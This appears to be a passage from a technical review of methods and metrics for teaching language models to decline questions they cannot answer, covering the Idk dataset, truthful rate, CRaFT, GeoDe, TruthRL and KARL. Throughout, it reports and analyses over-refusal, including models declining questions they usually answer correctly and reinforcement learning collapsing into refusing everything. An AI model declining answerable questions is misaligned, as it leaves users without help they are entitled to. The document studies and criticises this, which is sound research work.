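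Based on the label shares, an assistant that declined every question would have a truthful rate of 54.95% on TriviaQA, 75.35% on Natural Questions and 100% on ALCUNA. Nobody tested such an assistant, but it would have scored higher on Natural Questions and ALCUNA than every trained model in the table, including HIR, which scored 72.30% on Natural Questions.

*Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses the truthful rate, arguing that a perfect assistant can score 100% however many questions are labelled unknown. The highest possible share of justified refusals depends on that number. The truthful rate is therefore better for comparing an assistant with a perfect one. But the score for refusing every question still depends on the labels, so a rate of 72% could be impressive on one set of questions and lower than refusing everything would score on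 another.

The problem comes from how single questions are scored. If the model gets a question right 90% of the time but one of its ten labelling replies was wrong, the question is labelled "unknown". Declining it then earns full marks every time, while answering it earns 0.9 on average, even though a user would usually prefer the answer.

An assistant can't see the labels. If it answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the question has a *p*¹⁰ chance of being labelled known, so declining scores 1 − *p*¹⁰ on average and answering scores *p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.835. At 0.8, declining scores 0.89 and answering 0.8. An assistant trained only to maximise the truthful rate at a threshold of 1.0 would therefore decline questions that it gets right four times out of five. That may be the right policy for someone checking drug doses, but it is too cautious when a wrong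 answer does little harm, as in a pub quiz.

The truthful rate also differs from calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Kadavath and colleagues could test this because their models produced probabilities. The Idk assistants only answer or decline, and how confident they must be before they answer affects their truthful rate even if their underlying confidence is accurate. A perfectly calibrated model that answered whenever it was at least 60% sure would lose many points under the Idk labels.

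### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

Zhu and colleagues wanted a single score that takes account of both honesty and usefulness. Their Truthful Helpfulness Score starts from a graph with the share of correct answers on one axis and the share of wrong answers on the other, and compares the trained model's position with the original model's. The geometry reduces to

score = C − W × (C₀ / W₀)

Here C and W are the trained model's shares of correct and wrong answers, and C₀ and W₀ are the original model's. Refusals don't appear in the formula, so it needs no labels. An assistant that declines everything scores zero because it has no correct or wrong answers. The original model also scores zero, and a model that answers everything correctly scores 100.

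Each wrong answer cancels about 1.17 correct ones in this score, because the original model got 54.0% of TriviaQA questions right and 46.0% wrong. SFT then scores about 21.5 and best-of-ten about 27. These two figures are rough because they combine results from two teams, but best-of-ten would score higher than SFT for any plausible accuracy of the original model. Zhu and colleagues measured 11.5 for the prompted assistant.

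On Natural Questions, the new score removes the advantage of declining every question. Zhu and colleagues found that the original model answered 29.3% of these questions correctly. The preprint doesn't report wrong answers separately for this dataset, but their share can't exceed the share of untruthful replies. Even if every untruthful reply was a wrong answer, each trained assistant would score at least 3, compared with zero for declining every question.

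Their direct argument against the truthful rate is weaker. They imagine two trained versions of a model that originally got 50 of 100 questions right, and consider the second better.

| Original result | What the trained model does | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (50 questions) | Right | 30 | 25 |
| | Wrong | 10 | 10 |
| | Declines | 10 | 15 |
| Wrong (50 questions) | Right | 0 | 5 |
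| | Wrong | 10 | 5 |
| | Declines | 40 | 40 |

Zhu and colleagues report truthful rates of 80% and 75%, which would put the worse version ahead. By Cheng and colleagues' definition, however, both versions have 30 correct answers and 40 justified refusals, so they tie at 70%. It is still fair to criticize the truthful rate for this tie. The second version gives five fewer wrong answers and five more needless refusals, and the rate counts both kinds of error equally. On Zhu and colleagues' score, the two versions get 10 and 15.

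They also object that training changes what a model can answer while the labels stay the same. If the second version had declined the five questions it had newly learned, the truthful rate would have counted those refusals as justified. Relabelling the test for each trained model would fix this, but the models would no longer be scored on the same test.

Answering a question raises the Truthful Helpfulness Score, on average, whenever the chance of being right exceeds the original model's overall accuracy. That threshold is 54% on TriviaQA but only 29% on Natural Questions, where a wrong answer cancels 0.41 of a correct one. This is odd, because users have no obvious reason to mind errors less when the questions are harder. The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what people are using the assistant for, but they can't set the penalty in either score.

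### Larger models

Cheng and colleagues repeated SFT with the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat, each trained and tested on its own labels.

| Model size | Correct answers | Justified refusals | Needless refusals | Wrong answers | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 28.57% | 46.19% | 19.24% | 6.00% | 74.75% |
| 13 billion | 33.92% | 41.43% | 17.45% | 7.20% | 75.35% |
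| 70 billion | 57.78% | 22.68% | 10.78% | 8.66% | 80.55% |

(The 70-billion row contains a small misprint, since its four outcomes add up to 99.90%.)

Cheng and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at distinguishing what they know from what they don't. When the largest model answered, it was right 87% of the time, compared with about 83% for the smallest. But the researchers acknowledge that larger models also know the answers to more of the questions, so they use the truthful rate to compare models of different sizes, rather than comparing correct answers and justified refusals separately.

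The truthful rate has the same problem, because a model that knows more can score well without being any better at judging its own knowledge. The 70-billion model answered 57.78% of the questions correctly and needlessly declined another 10.78%, which it had originally answered correctly ten times out of ten. If it had answered everything, it would probably have got at least 68% right, so training raised its truthful rate by at most about 12 points over always answering. The smallest model's truthful rate was 20 points higher than if it had always declined, and slightly more than 20 points higher than if it had always answered. By this comparison, the largest model gained less than the smallest from learning when to decline.

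## Why training makes assistants decline questions they can answer

After supervised fine-tuning on the Idk dataset, Llama-2-7b-chat declined 43% of the questions it had earlier answered correctly in all ten attempts. Researchers call this over-refusal, and the dataset's labels probably understate it. Correct answers on TriviaQA fell by about 25 points from 54.0% before training, but needless refusals make up only 19.24% of the test questions. Much of the difference probably comes from questions labelled "unknown" that the assistant would still have answered correctly in a single attempt. Zhu and colleagues understate the fall because they use the share of known questions as the starting point. They also do this for Natural Questions, where they start from 24.65% although their own test gives 29.3%.

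### Raising the threshold

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the assistant on Idk datasets with different thresholds. A higher threshold puts more refusals into the training data. As the threshold rose, the assistant declined more questions and gave fewer correct answers, but its truthful rate went up. They conclude that a high threshold helps a model distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't.

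The rise in the truthful rate is weak evidence that the assistant's judgement improved. Suppose the model gets a question right seven times in ten. Declining it counts as a needless refusal at a threshold of 0.5 but as a justified one at 1.0. If the test labels change along with the training labels, the same refusals earn a better score even though the assistant's judgement hasn't changed. Cheng and colleagues also computed separate F1 scores for answering and declining. As the threshold rose, the score for declining rose and the score for answering fell. More caution and a larger share of unknown questions would produce that pattern without any improvement in judgement.

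### Labels made for another model

Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for Mistral-7B-Instruct and for Baichuan2-7B-Chat, then tested it against its own labels.

| Labels used in training | Correct answers | Justified refusals | Needless refusals | Wrong answers | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 28.57% | 46.19% | 19.24% | 6.00% | 74.75% |
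| Mistral | 18.35% | 50.65% | 27.68% | 3.31% | 69.00% |
| Baichuan | 8.85% | 53.07% | 36.37% | 1.71% | 61.92% |

An assistant trained on labels made for another model, Baichuan, declined 81% of the questions it could answer. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* infers that an assistant needs labels made specifically for it. But the paper also notes that the Mistral and Baichuan datasets contained more refusals, which alone could have made the assistant more cautious.

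Signal detection theory offers a rough way to separate caution from discrimination. Suppose every question raises some level of doubt, and the assistant declines when the doubt passes a cut-off. Suppose also that doubt follows two bell curves of equal width, one for known questions and one for unknown ones. The distance between the centres of the curves is

d′ = z(U) − z(K)

U is the share of unknown questions declined, K is the share of known questions declined, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. When an assistant becomes more cautious by moving its cut-off, U and K both rise but d′ stays the same.

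By this measure, d′ was 1.18 with the model's own labels, 1.13 with Mistral's and 0.95 with Baichuan's. Mistral's labels therefore made the assistant more cautious but hardly worse at telling the two kinds of question apart, while Baichuan's made it somewhat worse at this. The assistant's decisions matched the labels on 72.00% of questions with the model's own labels and 61.75% with Baichuan's. If the assistant trained on Baichuan's labels had kept a d′ of 1.18 and declined just as many known questions, the match would have been about 62.5%, so caution accounts for about nine-tenths of the loss. The calculation depends on the assumed bell curves and on one training run for each set of labels.

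An, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the mix of answers and refusals directly in *Purging the Gray Zone*. They kept the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share paired with answers rather than refusals. As that share rose, correct and wrong answers both increased. Cheng and colleagues could have ruled out the mix as an explanation by drawing the same share of refusals from each of the three sets of labels.

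### Knowledge or apparent difficulty

The result with Mistral's labels gives some reason to doubt that the assistant learned what Cheng and colleagues intended, which was to consult its own knowledge. If training on another model's successes and failures teaches the assistant almost as well which questions it can answer, much of what it learns may be which questions are hard for models in general.

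Another possible explanation is that training on Mistral's labels could still teach Llama to use an internal sense of its own knowledge. Two models trained on similar text will know many of the same facts, so Mistral's labels are often correct for Llama too, with some noise from the questions on which the two models differ. The decisive test would be to score those questions separately, as Kadavath and colleagues did with their two models, but the published Idk results don't separate them.

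### Similar questions with opposite labels

Zhu and colleagues propose two causes of over-refusal. The first, which they call static conflict, arises when the model represents two questions almost identically but is trained to answer one and decline the other. The model then learns to decline both.

They measured this using the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents a question in its last layer. For each question with a refusal, they found the most similar question with an answer, and counted a conflict if the cosine similarity of the two hidden states was above 0.97, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Conflicts were common across several models and datasets.

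In Zhu and colleagues' formula, the probability of the correct answer changes smoothly with the hidden state. Their argument that a small change in the hidden state can make this probability jump therefore doesn't hold as stated. The jump comes from turning a smooth quantity into a yes-or-no label, as the Ik threshold does.

### Labels that go out of date

The second proposed cause, dynamic conflict, is that fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer, but the labels stay the same. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions that it already answered well, then retested it on the questions it had got right less than half the time. Its performance improved on 69% of the retested questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, but on only 12% (5,034 of 42,457) of those from TriviaQA. Outdated labels probably explain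 only a small part of over-refusal on trivia, because few of those questions improved and an improvement doesn't necessarily turn an unknown question into a known one.

Their remedy, CRaFT, filters the training data to address both problems. It drops a poorly answered question if the brief training improved the model's performance on it. From the rest, it keeps the known questions with the most consistent replies and the unknown questions with the least consistent ones. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b-chat on TriviaQA.

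| Training data | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Sorted by correctness only | 41.3% | 18.3% | 40.4% |
| Consistency filter added | 45.2% | 20.5% | 34.3% |
| Outdated-label filter added | 38.5% | 15.7% | 45.8% |
| Both filters (CRaFT) | 38.5% | 12.9% | 48.6% |

CRaFT raised the Truthful Helpfulness Score from 19.7 to 23.3, mainly by reducing wrong answers. It did poorly as a remedy for over-refusal, since the assistant declined more questions and answered fewer correctly. Only the consistency filter, used alone, reduced refusals. One likely reason filtering didn't help more is that every filtered dataset had four refusals for each answer, so removing doubtful refusals changed which questions were paired with refusals but not the number of refusals.

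But the mix of labels can't be the whole explanation. With the same four-to-one ratio, sorting by correctness alone left 41.3% correct answers, compared with 28.57% after Idk fine-tuning. Heavier training may also have contributed, since Cheng and colleagues trained on almost 79,000 questions for ten epochs, while Zhu and colleagues used 10,000 for three.

### Treating borderline questions separately

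*Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* adds a middle category for questions that the model answers correctly fairly often but not reliably. In the main version, a question is "unknown" if fewer than 70% of the model's replies are correct. For questions in the middle category, training favours a correct reply over a wrong one instead of favouring a refusal.

The method adds a contrastive loss to ordinary fine-tuning:

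L = −log[ exp(cos(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(cos(h, h⁺)/τ) + exp(cos(h, h⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here h is the hidden state for the question with its target reply, h⁺ is the one for a good reply and h⁻ is the one for a bad reply. The loss falls as h becomes more similar to h⁺ than to h⁻. The constant τ, set to 0.01, makes small differences in similarity have a large effect on the loss.

On TriviaQA, Llama-2-7b-chat reached a truthful rate of 78.2%, compared with 73.2% in the researchers' rerun of Idk fine-tuning. Correct answers rose from 28.0% to 37.3%, while justified refusals fell from 45.2% to 40.9%. The middle class seems to be responsible for most of this change, since correct answers fell to 26.5% without its part of the contrastive loss. The new scores are close to those Cheng and colleagues had already obtained with DPO, which also trains on rejected replies.

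On Mistral, the new method lowered the rate of correct answers instead of raising it, from 31.4% to 24.4%, although the truthful rate rose slightly, from 72.2% to 73.5%. Mistral had answered 50.8% correctly when only prompted to admit ignorance, so the new method made over-refusal worse on this model.

An and colleagues discard borderline questions altogether. Their method, GeoDe, uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden state and predicts whether its answer will be correct. The probe draws a flat boundary between the two groups, and the distance of a question from the boundary is

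d = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

where x is the hidden state and w and b are the numbers that define the boundary. The researchers keep the 25% of questions farthest from it, label them by the side on which they fall, and fine-tune the model on those.

Each model's score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering known questions and one for declining unknown ones. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA.

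| Training questions | Combined score |
|---|---|
| No training, only a prompt | 63.2 |
| Unfiltered (R-Tuning) | 75.0 |
| All ten replies right or all ten wrong | 76.2 |
| Nearest quarter to the boundary | 73.2 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 |
| Farthest quarter (GeoDe) | 77.6 |

The steady rise with distance supports the idea that borderline questions make poor training examples. Discarding questions with mixed replies was enough to achieve almost half of GeoDe's gain over R-Tuning, and it requires no access to hidden states. Researchers could apply this filter to the Idk dataset, which already has ten replies per question. GeoDe has not been compared with Idk fine-tuning. An and colleagues include a baseline called "IDK", which they credit to Cheng and colleagues, but it uses only the prompt.

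GeoDe doesn't remove over-refusal either. In another test, An and colleagues gave the model a passage containing the answer. Without abstention training, it answered 71.2% of the questions correctly and 28.8% wrongly. The version of GeoDe with the best combined score on this test reduced wrong answers to 9.2%, but correct answers also fell, to 55.8%. An and colleagues consider over-refusal an inherent risk of this kind of fine-tuning.

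### How a fixed reward can lead to constant refusal

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by rewarding the model's replies as it produces them. TruthRL (Wei et al., 2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores 2*p* − 1 on average, so answering scores better than refusing whenever *p* is above 0.5. The truthful rate at an Ik threshold of 1.0 is much stricter, since declining scores better until *p* reaches about 0.835.

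Training can still go wrong, as Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, explain. For each question the model samples a group of replies, eight in their experiments, and the algorithm compares each reply's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (standard deviation of the group + a small constant)

If a group of eight replies contains six wrong answers and two refusals, the mean reward is −0.75. The refusals then get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong answers about −0.6, so training makes refusals more likely. Early in training, most groups that contain refusals are of this kind. Because the same refusal fits every question, the habit can easily spread to questions the model could answer.

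Once all eight replies to a question are refusals, they get the same reward, so each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing more from that question. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". With 64 questions per batch, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct quickly reached a 100% refusal rate on Natural Questions. Larger batches reduced the instability, but accuracy still dropped early in training.

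Their own method, KARL, estimates what the model knows from the same eight replies. If at least one is correct, correct answers earn 1 and everything else, including refusals, earns −1. If none is correct, refusals earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first stage of training, half of the data uses a simpler reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under this reward, a group containing only wrong answers and refusals has no effect on the model, which keeps it from learning to refuse too often. The second stage uses the KARL reward for all the data.

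| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Fixed three-way reward (TruthRL) | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

These results are on Natural Questions, which also supplied the training questions. The TruthRL row comes from Gao and colleagues' own run of its reward. KARL gave 7.8 points more correct answers than the fixed reward, but also 5.2 points more wrong ones. That is a good exchange unless a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

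Gao and colleagues stress that KARL reduced wrong answers while raising accuracy by four points over the prompted model. A more demanding comparison is the row for correct answers only, where reinforcement learning without any encouragement to decline brought correct answers to 56.3%. The model could therefore have scored almost 14 points higher than it did with KARL.

Training can also stop a model from declining any questions. This happened when the whole first stage rewarded only correct answers, and the second stage could not restore refusals because there were none left to reward. Training on questions that the original model usually got right had almost the same effect, and the model then declined only 0.5% of the test questions.

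### Leaving the decision to a separate model

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared training the answering model with training a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. The selector method resembles best-of-ten sampling in the Idk experiments, except that the selector judges a single answer. They used Qwen3-14B and set a required confidence level, τ. A correct answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and a refusal 0, so answering had a higher expected score than refusing only when the chance of being right exceeded τ.

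The selector learned from 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong. The baseline used the original model's probability that its own answer was true, adjusted to match how often it had been right on other questions. Averaged over confidence levels of 0.65 and 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions answered rose from 20.2% with the baseline to 30.9% with the selector, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Getting more answers with fewer errors is better evidence of an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones than most of the fine-tuning results, in which answers and errors usually both fell. Most of the extra answers came at the stricter 0.85 level, where the baseline had produced answers to only two of 2,000 questions.

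Terven and colleagues also tried four versions of reinforcement learning, running each three times. The differences between versions were inconclusive, and some changed direction from one run to the next. They note that if every sampled reply to a question attempts an answer, raising the penalty for errors lowers every reward by the same amount. Because training compares these replies with each other, the change cancels out and the model gets no signal to be more careful.

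The selector did less well on Natural Questions, a dataset it was not trained on. It beat the baseline, but its average score was slightly below zero, the score a system would get by declining every question. The marking required an exact text match, so many valid answers were marked wrong. After Terven and colleagues corrected a sample of the marks by hand, the average was still just below zero, within the margin of error.

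### Refusals in newer models

Tests of newer models also suggest that willingness to decline is partly a general habit. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names to make more than 60,000 names of things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry". They checked that none appeared in a collection of web pages, books and papers with over 2.3 trillion tokens. They counted any reply that gave information about one of these things as a hallucination.

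Among six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, Llama 3.1-8B hallucinated in 7.3% of replies and Qwen 2.5-7B in 9.1%, compared with 33.9% for Mistral 7B and 73.3% for Gemma 3-12B. The average rate was 16.2% when models were asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when they were asked what its name meant. Jung and Gonen also found failures in larger commercial models, but the ones they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, date from 2025 and are no longer among the leading models.

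The models that most often declined to answer questions about invented names also tended to decline relatively often when asked about real ones, so a low hallucination rate on invented names may partly reflect over-refusal.
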